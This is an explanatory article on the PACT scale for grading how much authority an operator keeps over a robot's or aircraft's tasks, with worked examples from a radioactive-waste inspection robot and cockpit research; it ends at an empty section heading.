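# Levels of autonomy for robots and the PACT scheme for operator authority

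## Where PACT came from and the ideas it rests on

PACT, short for Pilot Authority and Control of Tasks, is a six-level scale for grading how much authority a person keeps over each task a machine performs. British researchers devised it around 2000 for the cockpits of fast jets, and engineers have since applied it to uncrewed aircraft and robots. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of inspecting an offshore oil platform from the air that illustrate what the scale grades. In one, a pilot on the ground steers the aircraft around the structure by working its control surfaces over a radio link. In the other, the operator marks points of interest at a ground station, and software on the aircraft plans a route between them and flies it while the operator watches through its cameras. The aircraft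 may be identical, but the pilot decides where it goes next in the first case, while in the second the software chooses the route between the operator's points.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person at a distance decides on the robot's movements and commands them as they happen. The Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, had a teleoperated robot called MASCOT. Five operators worked its two arms, each with seven degrees of freedom, and motors in the controls let them feel the forces the arms met. Fisher and colleagues name two duties of a remotely controlled machine, neither of which involves a decision: to give the operator a usable picture of the scene and to transmit commands accurately.

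Automation and autonomy are harder to separate. *The Journey Towards Autonomy in Civil Aerospace* (2020), from the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), distinguishes them by who decides the steps. An automated system follows a series of operations towards an outcome, both set by people in advance. An autonomous system decides for itself how to achieve its mission as conditions change. ATI adds that autonomous systems learn, but this condition is too strict for grading robots, since the inspection aircraft's route planner chooses a route whether or not it learns anything from the flight. A robot need only choose for itself among goals, plans or courses of action to count as autonomous.

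UK aviation law applies a different test, counting an uncrewed flight as autonomous only when no remote pilot is able to intervene. By that standard, the inspection aircraft is not autonomous, because its operator can intervene. Nor is any task on the PACT scale, because the pilot can interrupt even at the top level. An engineer and a lawyer may therefore disagree about whether an aircraft is autonomous or remotely piloted. This matters in practice because the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends reforms for both kinds, meant to hold them to the same level of safety as crewed flight. According to the online course page *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency regards both the concept of autonomy and its levels as unsettled.

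How much a robot does on its own can also change during a job. The control system in *MOSAIC* (2026), built for teams of different robots, lets an operator drive any robot directly or give it a target position to reach by itself. A robot that needs an expert to pick the exact spot for a measurement suspends its mission and waits. A single grade for the whole robot would be wrong much of the time, which is a good reason to grade each task separately, as PACT does.

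### Authority, responsibility and situation awareness

Authority is the right to make, approve, veto or interrupt a decision. Responsibility for a task is the duty to carry it out. An airline captain who tells the first officer to fly the approach hands over responsibility for that task but keeps the authority to take back the controls. PACT depends on the same distinction, so a computer can carry out a task while the pilot keeps authority over it.

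Responsibility can also mean blame, and delegating a task does not settle who bears it. Fisher and colleagues list the question of who or what is at fault among the problems that arise once a robot makes its own decisions. A PACT level records only who may decide, so it does not determine who is at fault.

An operator who has lost track of events can make little use of authority. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account of situation awareness, defining it as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. Jones and Endsley later traced most failures of situation awareness in aviation to the first step, where people missed or misread information. Remote operators are more likely to make such errors because they have only sensors and displays to go on, and the link may be slow.

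### Why pilots resisted a safety net

From the late 1980s, researchers in aviation medicine and human factors studied how heavy workload and hard manoeuvring affect fast-jet pilots. A tight turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out, which is called G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC). Spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude, can be harder to notice. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper for a NATO symposium in April 2002, Taylor, Brown and Dickson describe a jet that is nose-down and gaining speed. The forces on the inner ear can feel like level flight, and a pilot looking down at a digital map cannot see the horizon to correct the impression. This is Type I disorientation, in which the pilot does not know that anything is wrong. In Type II the pilot recognises the disorientation, and in Type III the pilot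 recognises it but cannot overcome it.

In US Air Force records for 1991 to 2000, disorientation accounted for 20.2% of Class A mishaps, the most serious category. These disorientation mishaps killed 60 people and cost more than $1.4 billion. Poor management of attention was the most common contributor.

One proposed remedy was a "safety net", a system that would detect an impaired pilot, take over the aircraft and return control when the pilot recovered. Pilots accepted the idea only guardedly, doubting that the monitoring would be reliable or that an automatic recovery would make tactical sense in combat. Taylor and colleagues write that overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell". Parts of the safety net entered service, including ground-proximity warnings, automatic protection against G forces and limits on how violently an aircraft can manoeuvre. Designers still lacked a trustworthy way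 to detect an impaired pilot and act on it, preferably without overriding the pilot.

### From Fitts's list to an electronic crew member

The older approach was to fix the division of labour between people and machines. In 1951 a group under the American psychologist Paul Fitts, writing on air traffic control, listed what each does better. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. Machines were better at quick and forceful responses, repetitive work, computation and doing several things at once. A designer could then give each function to whichever did it better. But such a list assumes that the person is fully capable, which a fast-jet pilot may not always be. A pilot whose judgement is better than the computer's in level flight may be unable to exercise any after a blackout, so the right division can change within seconds.

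American military programmes tried a more flexible arrangement. In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US Air Force funded the Pilot's Associate, software meant to serve as an electronic crew member. Its modes ran from Inactive to Associate, so the amount of help could vary, and its designers worked to the rule that the pilot is in charge. The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for helicopters. The British researchers learned from the Army's programme that an aid has to anticipate what the pilot expects and intends, which requires built-in knowledge of the mission's plans and goals.

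Christopher Miller, who had worked on the helicopter programme, joined Bonner and Taylor in applying that lesson in Britain. They did so in the Cognitive Cockpit project (COGPIT), a three-year project for the Ministry of Defence at the Farnborough laboratories of the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA). Separate software modules monitored the pilot, assessed the aircraft's situation and managed the sharing of tasks. Bonner, Taylor and Miller's 2000 paper, "Tasking Interface Manager", described the task-sharing module. The pilot could use this module to give the computer a job much as one would give it to another skilled crew member, by stating a goal, a task, part of a plan or a constraint. The pilot and the software had to work from the same model of the mission's tasks, or the software would do something the pilot didn't intend.

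The project's test case was an overloaded pilot. The 2002 paper later extended the project's methods to disoriented and unconscious pilots. In the scenario demonstrated to the ministry on 23 March 2001, a pilot is flying an imaginary future strike aircraft home after bombing an airfield. Two missile batteries appear without warning, a near miss starts a fuel leak, and the pilot must choose a new route to a diversion airfield. The designers meant the scenario to be too hard for anyone flying without help. Phil O'Dell, a Royal Air Force test pilot, flew it successfully and repeatedly.

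That is good evidence that the parts worked together but rather weak evidence of how much they help, because Taylor and colleagues name only one pilot and give no results for the same flight without the aid. They added the disorientation episode to the story afterwards, as a walk-through on paper. They remark that such a system could have saved the 60 lives and the $1.4 billion, but this is true only if it would have prevented every accident of this kind.

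### Consent given in advance

The project answered the pilots' objection with what Taylor and colleagues call contractual autonomy. Aircrew in co-operative air defence already spoke of making contracts with one another, and the project borrowed the term. The pilot agrees beforehand how far the computer may go with each task and in what circumstances that may change, and the computer works within those terms. The pilot keeps authority but delegates responsibility for performing the task. In the demonstration scenario, for example, the computer starts an evasive manoeuvre at the fully automatic level as a missile closes in, and the pilot interrupts it with a last-ditch manoeuvre of his own.

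On this view, a computer that recovers a diving jet while its pilot is unconscious is carrying out an instruction the pilot gave on the ground. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but an unconscious pilot cannot withdraw consent. The contract still includes the right to interrupt, but nobody on board can use it, so in practice the pilot exercised that authority before take-off or not at all. Pilots may well find this easier to accept than an override they never agreed to, but Taylor and colleagues report no test of whether they do.

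The group also did not want the computer to take over whenever it could. They thought warnings, advice and partial help were probably always preferable to full automation, even temporary automation, for pilots in Type I or Type II disorientation. Their reasons included that automatic systems can be unpredictable, that pilots need time to regain control, and that pilots may trust the machine too much and lose skills they don't use. A scheme with only "on" and "off" could not have offered these intermediate forms of help.

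PACT also had to be simple enough to use in combat. It has three main modes, commanded, assisted and automatic. The assisted mode contains four levels, which makes six levels in all, compared with ten in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. The four assisted levels (At Call, Advisory, In Support and Direct Support) are named after army terms for the kinds of support that land forces give, because the designers wanted labels that fitted ideas their military users already had. The names are less helpful outside the military. A technician who inspects nuclear plants probably doesn't know the army terms, and she could not tell from the names alone that the computer waits for her approval at In Support but acts unless she stops it at Direct Support.

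### Authorisation or authority

Writers expand the acronym PACT in different ways. In 2002 Taylor and colleagues wrote "pilot authorisation and control of tasks" and credited the framework to Bonner and Taylor. The same paper uses "Pilot Authority" as a column heading in its table and for its diagram of the levels. Later texts put "authority" into the name itself, though it is uncertain exactly when this began, and usage never became uniform. *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* has "Pilot Authorization and Task Control" in its text and "Pilot authority and tasks control" under its figure. If that figure comes from ATI's report, as the page's citation suggests, the "authority" wording was in print by 2020.

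All these names refer to one scheme. "Authority" describes it better than "authorisation" because every level sets how much authority the pilot has, whereas the pilot authorises actions at only one level, In Support.

### From cockpits to robots

The Cognitive Cockpit team had uncrewed aircraft in mind from the beginning. Taylor and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that a pilot on the ground can lose track of an aircraft's relation to the earth just as a pilot on board can, and is already partly out of the loop. By then most of the team had moved to QinetiQ, the company that the government formed from much of DERA, while Taylor was at Dstl, the laboratory that the ministry kept. The scale needed little change for uncrewed aircraft because its levels describe the relation between a person and a computer over a task, whether or not the person is in the vehicle.

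Robotics also needed terms for levels of autonomy. Remote control takes people out of danger but tends to make the work slower and more prone to error. Letting the robot make some of the decisions can recover the lost efficiency. Fisher and colleagues diagram this trade-off, though they concede that the views behind it are often anecdotal. For aircraft, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the same progression, from a pilot on board to a remote pilot to a vehicle that controls itself.

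Fisher's group helped bring PACT into this field. Its members worked across three hubs of the UK's "Robots for a Safer World" programme, which covered nuclear sites, offshore structures and space. Their paper *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* gives PACT as its example of a scale of autonomy and cites Bonner, Taylor and Miller's 2000 cockpit paper. The group drew more on the idea of graded delegation than on the six levels, and organised its own discussion around direct control, remote control, supervised behaviour and autonomy. It also warned readers to be clear about which scale they are using.

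PACT was not designed to record where the operator is, and applying it to robots exposed this gap. A jet flown by hand from its cockpit and a robot driven by radio from another building are both at level 0, Commanded. Fisher's group treats them as separate cases, and *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots in service, makes teleoperation the lowest level of its own scale, A0. Anyone who gives a robot a PACT level therefore has to state separately where the operator is and what the operator can see from there.

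## Sorting a robot's functions into fixed, adaptive and autonomous behaviour

A PACT level also does not describe how a robot produces its behaviour. Two robots that drive down an aisle without anyone's approval have the same level, even if one replays a recorded route and the other plans its own. An engineer has to tell them apart before choosing a level, because a robot that plans its own route can take one that nobody foresaw.

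### Three kinds of behaviour

In their work on verification, which means checking that a system meets its requirements, Fisher, Collins and colleagues distinguished automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018). An automatic system carries out prescribed activities in a rigid cycle, and its designers generally fix any options in advance. An adaptive system improves its performance through feedback from its surroundings, typically by tight continuous control. An autonomous system makes decisions based on its own view of the current situation, taking into account its internal goals and beliefs as well as its surroundings. It may even disregard sensor readings it judges inaccurate. "Fixed" is a safer word than "automatic" here because the top level of PACT is called Automatic and means something else.

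In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023), Dennis and Fisher give the example of a legged robot walking in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. It takes smaller, slower steps on the ice and lifts its legs higher on the sand. This is adaptive behaviour, however much the gait changes, because the robot never leaves its line. They would call it autonomous only if the robot could also leave the line to examine something of interest.

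*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper co-written by staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, illustrates the three types of behaviour with a vacuum cleaner. A fixed cleaner follows the same path around a room every time, while an adaptive one spends longer on the dirtiest area. An autonomous cleaner can do either, or put the job off until tomorrow because someone in the house is asleep.

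*Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture* (2021) says that automatic farm machinery may handle some variation but cannot define its own goals or choose its own path to a goal. Handling variation is therefore weak evidence that a function is autonomous, and anyone classifying the function has to check whether the robot selects its own goals or the path to them.

An illustration in the 2018 paper by Fisher and colleagues could serve as a test for telling adaptive systems from autonomous ones. If the same situation keeps recurring, an adaptive system makes the same decision every time, whereas an autonomous one may eventually do something different. The test is unreliable on its own because an autonomous planner with no memory of earlier visits will also repeat its decisions, while a fixed cleaning robot with a random turn in its program will vary its behaviour.

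*Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a continuum from fixed automation through feedback control and adaptive robotics to goal-directed agency. The continuum organises the subject without strict boundaries, so similar behaviour can appear in two categories. The survey classes a mobile robot that takes another route when an aisle is blocked as adaptive, because designers have bounded its possible tasks and responses. A few paragraphs later, it uses choosing another path around an obstruction as an example of the goal-directed selection it presents as central to agency. Someone deciding what to test needs one classification, even though the overlap is harmless on a continuum. Rerouting is a narrow form of autonomous behaviour, because the robot chooses between courses of action. The survey also notes that autonomy may differ between parts of the same task,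 so the sorting, like a PACT grading, has to be applied to individual functions.

### The sorting procedure

Sorting starts with a list of functions, each written as something the robot does. "Choose the next container" is specific enough to sort, unlike "navigation". The 2021 white paper recommends that developers define every task, for instance by its expected inputs and outputs, a step-by-step description and the ways it could fail. Where those definitions exist, they supply most of the list.

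Then work through three questions for each function:

1. What did people settle before the mission? It may be a sequence of movements, a rule, a goal or a threshold.
2. What may vary during the mission, and within what limits?
3. Does the robot select among goals, plans or courses of action?

A function is autonomous if the robot chooses its own course of action, even if the rest of the function is routine. It is adaptive if the robot only adjusts how it does a set task, within preset limits. Otherwise it is fixed. When two parts of a function belong in different categories, they are listed separately. For example, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* mentions a robot that plans its own path towards a goal imposed by a remote controller. The list would have one entry for the person setting the goal and another for the robot planning the path.

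Most vehicles need their functions classified separately. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes a common design in which reactive or adaptive components handle fast interaction with the surroundings, while a "rational agent", software that plans according to its own goals, makes the high-level choices. Dennis and Fisher regard lane driving and obstacle avoidance in a driverless car as essentially adaptive, though software increasingly chooses the route.

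The boundary between adaptive and autonomous functions is often hard to draw, mostly because it is unclear what counts as "selecting" a course of action. Under model predictive control, for example, a controller computes a sequence of motor commands for a short period ahead, applies the first command, takes new measurements and computes again. In a literal sense, it selects the best of many sequences. The function is adaptive if all the sequences are ways of holding the same line, but autonomous if they include passing a person on the left or on the right, because those options carry different risks. A workable rule is to count options as different courses of action when a supervisor would want to know which one the robot took.

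A robot's repairs to itself also need to be classified carefully. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) separates self-adaptive systems, which continually alter their behaviour in a feedback loop, from reconfigurable systems, which decide how best to change themselves. For example, a robot is adapting when it brightens its lamp as a camera degrades, but it is selecting a plan when it decides whether to abandon the photographs and finish the round with its radiation detector alone.

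### A robot in a radioactive-waste store

The 2021 overview by Fisher and colleagues includes a robot that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and categorises them for decommissioning. A hypothetical tracked robot doing similar work leaves a charging dock, drives along the aisles of a store, photographs each container, measures the radiation beside it and returns to the dock. Its operator sits in a control room on the other side of the shielding. Five of its functions are sorted below, with invented figures.

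| Function | What people set beforehand | What may vary, and within what limits | Does the robot select? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a taught aisle | The route, which an engineer recorded by driving it once | Only the starting time | No | Fixed |
| Stopping at an obstacle | A rule to stop if the scanner detects anything within one metre | Only the moment of stopping | No | Fixed |
| Correcting for wheel slip | The intended speed and heading | The speed of each track, by up to 15% | No | Adaptive |
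| Choosing the next container | The purpose of the round and the permitted aisles | The order of visits, within those aisles | Yes, among goals | Autonomous |
| Deciding when to turn back | The dock's position and a minimum charge | The end of the round, at any charge above the minimum | Yes, between continuing and returning | Autonomous |

The term "obstacle handling" could cover fixed, adaptive or autonomous behaviour. Stopping at an obstacle is fixed, even though it depends on the surroundings, because the robot has only one response and cannot vary how it carries it out. The obstacle avoidance that Dennis and Fisher call adaptive involves steering around the obstruction. Backing out and taking another aisle is autonomous because the robot chooses a route.

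On a tracked robot, wheel slip means that the tracks slide over the floor. The robot compares its actual movement with the movement it commanded and speeds up or slows down each track to compensate. It stays on the taught route throughout, so this is the same kind of adjustment as the legged robot makes on ice. If slip exceeds 15%, the robot stops and reports.

The robot chooses its next container by ranking them on the time since their last inspection, any corrosion in earlier photographs and their distance. If the engineers had given it an ordered list instead, the function would be fixed. The rule "Go to the nearest container not yet visited" is harder to classify, because engineers wrote it in advance but the robot uses it to select a goal. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a similar case, a robot in an assembly plant that may work independently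 and even intelligently. The paper calls this robot automated because people control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict all its decisions. In the same way, the nearest-container function is fixed in practice if nothing in the store moves, since anyone could write out the order of visits beforehand. If staff move containers between rounds, nobody could predict the order, and the function is autonomous despite its simple rule, because a system need not be particularly intelligent to be autonomous.

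Turning back could be a fixed, adaptive or autonomous behaviour. It is fixed if the robot always returns at 30% charge, and adaptive if the robot raises that threshold as it gets farther from the dock. The robot in the table weighs its remaining charge and the radiation its electronics have absorbed against the value of inspecting more containers, so its decision is autonomous.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and continued learning

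Writers disagree about whether a thermostat makes decisions. The 2021 white paper says it does not. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* says it does, but that there is no benefit in describing such a simple device in terms of goals and beliefs. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) classes it as automated, because an explicit controller serves a fixed set of goals and the readings need no interpretation. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat has partial feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, but it is not an agent.

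This disagreement is mostly about the word "decision". It hardly affects the sorting, because none of these works describes the thermostat as choosing goals or plans. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off at set temperatures is fixed, and one that varies the heat with the size of the error is adaptive. The same distinction applies to feedback controllers in robots. *Physical AI* notes that correcting local errors does not amount to selecting behaviour at the level of the task.

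A learned policy is a program, often a neural network, that engineers train to turn observations into actions. Its behaviour can be adaptive even if they freeze it before use, so that its internal numbers no longer change. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method that the survey describes, one learned module uses a walking robot's recent observations and actions to infer conditions the robot cannot observe directly, such as a change in its load or in the ground. A learned walking policy then takes these into account, so the robot can adapt without further training. A frozen policy could also be autonomous, if engineers had trained it to pick containers.

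With a frozen policy, the difficulty is more often in identifying the limits. An engineer can point to the 15% in the slip controller's design, but a network may contain no such figure, so someone has to impose the limit from outside. The white paper recommends a "governor", a component that is easier to analyse and checks the network's output before it can affect the robot's movements. If the governor caps the track speeds, that cap is the limit to record.

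A function can keep learning in service and still be adaptive. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021) recognises both rule-based and self-evolving forms of adaptation. A slip controller that improves its estimate of the floor's grip after every round remains adaptive, provided its 15% limit does not change. However, the behaviour of a function that learns no longer depends only on what people settled before the mission. A container planner that learns from operators' corrections may have different priorities in March than in January. The record should therefore include a date, the software version and a note of what learning may alter. If learning may alter the limits, the function no longer meets the definition of adaptive behaviour, and it is prudent to treat it as autonomous.

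### Plans from language and vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and produces a robot's movements. Some recent robots divide this work into layers, which an engineer can sort separately as fixed, adaptive or autonomous. *Physical AI* describes one such system, Helix 02, from the robot maker Figure. Its System 2 layer interprets the scene and the instruction and puts behaviours in order. System 1 uses the resulting goals, along with images, touch and body sensing, to set target positions for the joints 200 times a second. System 0 sends motor commands 1,000 times a second to keep the body on those targets.

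System 2 chooses a plan, so it is autonomous, and System 0 is adaptive. System 1 is harder to place. If its goals leave open only how the joints should move, it is adaptive, but if they leave open which of two objects to pick up, it makes that choice itself and is autonomous. The goals are latent codes, numbers with no direct translation into words, so an engineer cannot simply read how much they leave open. Tests with two suitable objects in view would be more informative than the diagram.

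A model's behaviour can't be classified from the label "VLA" alone. *Physical AI* describes a 2025 system by Cui and colleagues in which one model controlled a robot hand from vision and touch, and another controlled the arm and hand together. Touch helped the hand-only model, but when the researchers fed the same signals directly into the arm-and-hand model, its success rate fell from 95% to 82%. According to the survey, this is because the combined model mainly selects where to reach and place, and touch contributes little to that decision. This single comparison suggests that the two models performed different functions despite sharing a label. Adjusting a grip is adaptive, while selecting where to reach may well be autonomous.

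When a single network converts instructions into motor commands, there is no separate planning component to inspect, but the engineer can still classify the network by which decisions the operator's instruction leaves to the robot. If an operator types "check the rusty containers", the inspection robot has to decide which containers count as rusty, which to visit first and how close to go. These count as selections even though no explicit line of code makes them. The network therefore belongs with the autonomous functions unless something outside it restricts the robot to a named container and route.

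A language model may also plan before the mission. Suppose it drafts Tuesday's route on Monday, and an engineer checks and loads the draft. Following that route on Tuesday is fixed behaviour, although drafting it was autonomous. If the robot can consult the model again when it meets a blocked aisle, it also plans during the mission, and that planning needs its own entry.

### Behaviour and authority are separate

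Definitions of autonomy often combine how a robot arrives at an action with whether a person has a say in it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. The two aspects can vary independently, as a grid of possible arrangements for the inspection robot shows.

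| | Robot only advises | Robot acts once the operator approves | Robot acts without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Displays "return due" at 30% charge while the operator drives | Starts the taught aisle when the operator confirms | Stops at an obstacle |
| **Adaptive** | Suggests a lower speed as the floor gets more slippery | Adjusts its speed to the floor after the operator agrees | Corrects for wheel slip |
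| **Autonomous** | Ranks the containers for the operator to choose from | Proposes the next container and waits | Decides to turn back and does so |

The columns correspond roughly to the PACT levels Advisory, In Support and Automatic. Stopping at an obstacle is one of the robot's simplest functions, but it has to run without approval because the robot might hit the obstacle while waiting for an answer. The container planner is far more complex but could remain advisory for its whole service life. *Physical AI* makes a similar distinction, in which a robot may plan its own route but need authorisation for a safety-critical manipulation.

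PACT's "Automatic" is therefore easy to misread. Someone who finds "turning back: Automatic" in a specification may picture a simple battery threshold, when the entry means only that the robot acts without waiting for approval. Dennis and Fisher call the same level "Full Autonomy", which can wrongly suggest that a plain obstacle stop at that level involves deliberation. It is better to specify both the kind of behaviour and the PACT level, as in "stopping at an obstacle: fixed, PACT 5" and "deciding when to turn back: autonomous, PACT 5".

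### What a wrong sorting costs

Suppose the team records turning back as adaptive because it responds to the battery. They then test it like a feedback controller, checking that its model of the battery is accurate and that it copes with cold weather and worn tracks. The robot passes, and in service it always gets home. But it also turns back early instead of visiting the farthest row, so a corroding container there goes uninspected for months. The team missed this because no test made the robot choose between saving charge and reaching a distant container.

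In the overview by Fisher and colleagues, a barrel-inspecting robot detects what looks like a leak, with liquid moving towards it. The robot may lack the sensors to tell a harmful spill from water, and it has to decide whether to analyse the liquid or move away, and whom to inform. Fisher's group thinks that designers cannot specify all such decisions in advance. A team that classified the whole episode as obstacle avoidance might verify only that the robot avoids the liquid. In Dennis and Fisher's account, engineers once asked mainly what a system does and when. With an autonomous function, they also have to ask why it chose one action over another, and they may leave that question out of the test plan if they have mislabelled the function.

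Errors in the other direction tend to waste effort. A team that calls the obstacle stop autonomous will look for reasoning in a one-line rule and have less time for the container planner. Calling slip correction fixed is more dangerous, because nobody will think to record or monitor its limit. The controller can keep compensating for a failing track until it has no correction left, perhaps at the far end of the store.

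## The six PACT levels and how they compare with other scales

Each function on the sorted list needs a PACT level, which records who has authority over it. Taylor and colleagues' 2002 paper includes a table that defines the levels. The version below keeps its content but replaces "pilot" with "operator" and simplifies some of the terms.

| Level | Mode | What the computer may do | What the operator may do | What information must pass to the operator |
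|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Commanded | Commanded | Nothing | Everything | None from the computer, since operators can see their own performance |
| 1 At Call | Assisted | Advise, if asked | Everything, including asking for advice | Advice, on request |
| 2 Advisory | Assisted | Advise without being asked | Accept the advice or not | Advice before the action |
| 3 In Support | Assisted | Advise and, if authorised, act | Accept the advice and authorise the action | Advice before the action, feedback on it, and warnings if it fails |
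| 4 Direct Support | Assisted | Take the advised action unless the operator revokes it | Revoke the action | Feedback on the action, and warnings if it fails |
| 5 Automatic | Automatic | Act with full autonomy | Interrupt | Whether the function is on or off, warnings of failure, and performance only if required |

At levels 0, 1 and 2 the computer cannot carry out the task, and these levels differ only in the advice it gives. At level 3 it can act once the operator authorises it. At level 4 it can act without authorisation, though the operator can still stop it. The original table also describes who supports whom. The computer backs up the pilot at level 3, called In Support, and the roles are reversed at level 4, called Direct Support.

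The original table lists advice ahead of the action for levels 1 to 3, but only feedback and warnings of failure for level 4. Level 4 also needs advance notice, because an operator can't revoke an action they don't know about. In the Cognitive Cockpit demonstration, the computer gave this notice with the message "About to chaff" before it released chaff to confuse a missile's radar. Anyone who copies the table into a robot's specification should add this kind of announcement to the level 4 row.

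### The three modes

Commanded and Automatic modes have one level each, and Assisted mode has four. Either the pilot or a rule agreed in advance can move a task among those four levels.

"Assisted" is too broad for a specification, because it covers both a computer that waits for approval and one that doesn't. Taylor and colleagues proposed changes for a pilot who knows he is disoriented and is trying to cope. One change moves the ground-collision avoidance system from level 3, where it needs the pilot's authorisation to act, to level 4, where it acts unless he stops it. Both levels are in the Assisted mode, so a pilot who knew only the mode wouldn't know that the system no longer needed his authorisation.

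### One decision at six levels

Suppose the inspection robot is at the far end of the waste store with 34% of its charge left and two containers still to visit. It estimates that the drive back to the dock will use 20% and judges that it should turn back now. The next table shows what happens next at each PACT level. The messages and figures are invented.

| Level | What the operator receives | If the operator agrees | If the operator refuses | If the operator stays silent |
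|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Commanded | The battery reading | There is no proposal, so the operator has to think of returning and command it | There is no proposal to refuse | The round continues |
| 1 At Call | Advice to return, but only after asking | The operator plans the return and commands it | The round continues | The robot gives no advice and the round continues |
| 2 Advisory | "Return advised" | The operator plans the return and commands it | The round continues | The round continues |
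| 3 In Support | "Option: return to dock" | The robot returns | The round continues | The option lapses and the round continues |
| 4 Direct Support | "About to return", with 30 seconds to stop it | The robot returns | The round continues | The robot returns after 30 seconds |
| 5 Automatic | An indication that automatic return is on | No agreement is needed and the robot returns | The operator interrupts a return that has already begun | The robot returns |

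The 30 seconds at level 4 are the veto window, the time the operator has to stop an action after the robot announces it. Level 5 has no veto window. An operator who disagrees can still halt the robot, but by then it may have driven half the length of the aisle and used charge that it needed for the last two containers.

At level 3, the proposed action does not happen if the operator doesn't answer, which isn't always safe. If a pilot ignores an offer to release chaff, the chaff stays on the aircraft for later. But if a robot's operator ignores an offer to return, the robot goes on inspecting containers until it can no longer get home, and someone has to recover it from a radioactive area. A specification for level 3 should therefore state what the robot does while it waits for an answer, such as carrying on, stopping, or moving somewhere easier to reach.

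### The silence test

An operator may be silent because she agrees, is dealing with another alarm, has left the room, or never saw the message because the radio link failed. The robot receives nothing in any of these cases. Its response to this silence is the most informative single fact about its PACT level.

If nobody can answer, the robot turns back only at levels 4 and 5. Level 4 then works like level 5 with a short delay, even though the specification still gives an operator a veto. An assessor who sees level 4, "Direct Support", in a specification should ask how often somebody will be at the console and whether the robot's announcement can reach them before relying on the veto.

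In the demonstration for the Ministry of Defence, silence had both meanings within a few seconds. When a missile battery's radar appeared, the computer planned several countermeasures. Jamming the radar was at level 3, and turning the aircraft across the radar's line of sight was at level 2. Chaff started at level 5 and dropped to level 4 once less than 30% of it remained. Taylor and colleagues' timeline is hard to follow in places, but it appears to show that if the pilot did nothing, the jamming option lapsed and the chaff went out. The wording of the messages helped him tell these cases apart. The computer announced jamming as "Option jam", chaff at level 5 as "Auto chaff" and chaff at level 4 as "About to chaff". A robot's designer can easily do the same by making every message show what will happen if nobody replies.

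The team also seems to have relied on level 4 working as level 5 when the pilot can't respond. In its plan for a pilot who cannot overcome disorientation, including one who has blacked out, recovery of the aircraft rises only to level 4. An unconscious pilot can't revoke the recovery, so the aircraft recovers itself. A pilot who comes round in time can still veto it, and the computer doesn't first have to detect that he is awake. But the veto window delays recovery even when the pilot can't use it. In the printed timeline for this case, the aircraft is down to 1,000 feet above the ground when the automatic recovery begins, so a window of even a few seconds could be too long.

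The test also exposes wrong labels. A robot may display "Please confirm return to dock", wait a minute and then return anyway. This is level 4, because the robot acts if the operator doesn't respond, though its makers might well describe it as requiring confirmation. Another robot may announce that it is about to return but hold its position until the console acknowledges the message. If the console's software sends the acknowledgement automatically, the robot is still at level 4, and the acknowledgement shows only that the link works. If a person has to press a key to send it, the robot is at level 3.

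DARPA, the American defence research agency that helped fund the Pilot's Associate, has used "permissive" for a setting in which the machine needs the operator's permission, as at level 3, and "veto" for one in which it proceeds unless the operator objects, as at level 4. "Veto" is much clearer than "Direct Support". "Permissive" is easier to misread, because in ordinary English a permissive supervisor lets things happen, which is nearly the opposite of what the setting does. Engineers who work with industrial controls are less likely to misread it, since they already use "permissive" for a signal that must be present before a machine can start.

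### What the operator still has to work out

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the operator's silence means, while levels 2 and 3 differ in how much of the decision the operator has to think through. Taylor used a decision ladder, a diagram that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised in the 1970s, to compare levels 2 and 3. Going up one side of the ladder, a person notices that something needs attention, gathers information and identifies the situation. At the top, they weigh the options against their goals. Going down the other side, they choose a task, plan how to do it and carry it out. Rasmussen drew it as a ladder so that he could show shortcuts across it, since an experienced person often goes straight from recognising a situation to a familiar response without weighing the options.

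Applied to the robot's return, the ladder gives the following comparison.

| Step | Level 2, Advisory | Level 3, In Support |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a decision is due | The robot's message prompts the operator | The robot's message prompts the operator |
| Read the charge and the distance to the dock | The operator may check or skip this | The operator may check or skip this |
| Weigh returning against finishing the round | The operator may redo this or accept the advice | The operator may redo this or accept the advice |
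| Decide | The operator must do this | The operator must do this |
| Plan the route back | The operator must do this | The operator may check the robot's route or skip this |
| Carry out the return | The operator must command it | The robot does it |

At levels 2 and 3, an operator can skip the analysis and go straight from the message to a decision. At level 2 the operator then has to plan and command the journey, which may reveal a mistake. Someone tracing a route home might notice that a colleague has closed an aisle, or that the dock is nearer than the robot's estimate implies. At level 3 the operator only has to make the decision, which may take one press of a button. The operator exercises full authority with each approval, but could approve 50 returns in a row without ever reading the charge.

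This does not necessarily make Level 3 worse, because it is quicker and the operator may have other robots to watch. The scale shows only which steps the operator is free to skip. Experiments are needed to find out whether operators do skip them, and with what results.

### Ten levels and four stages

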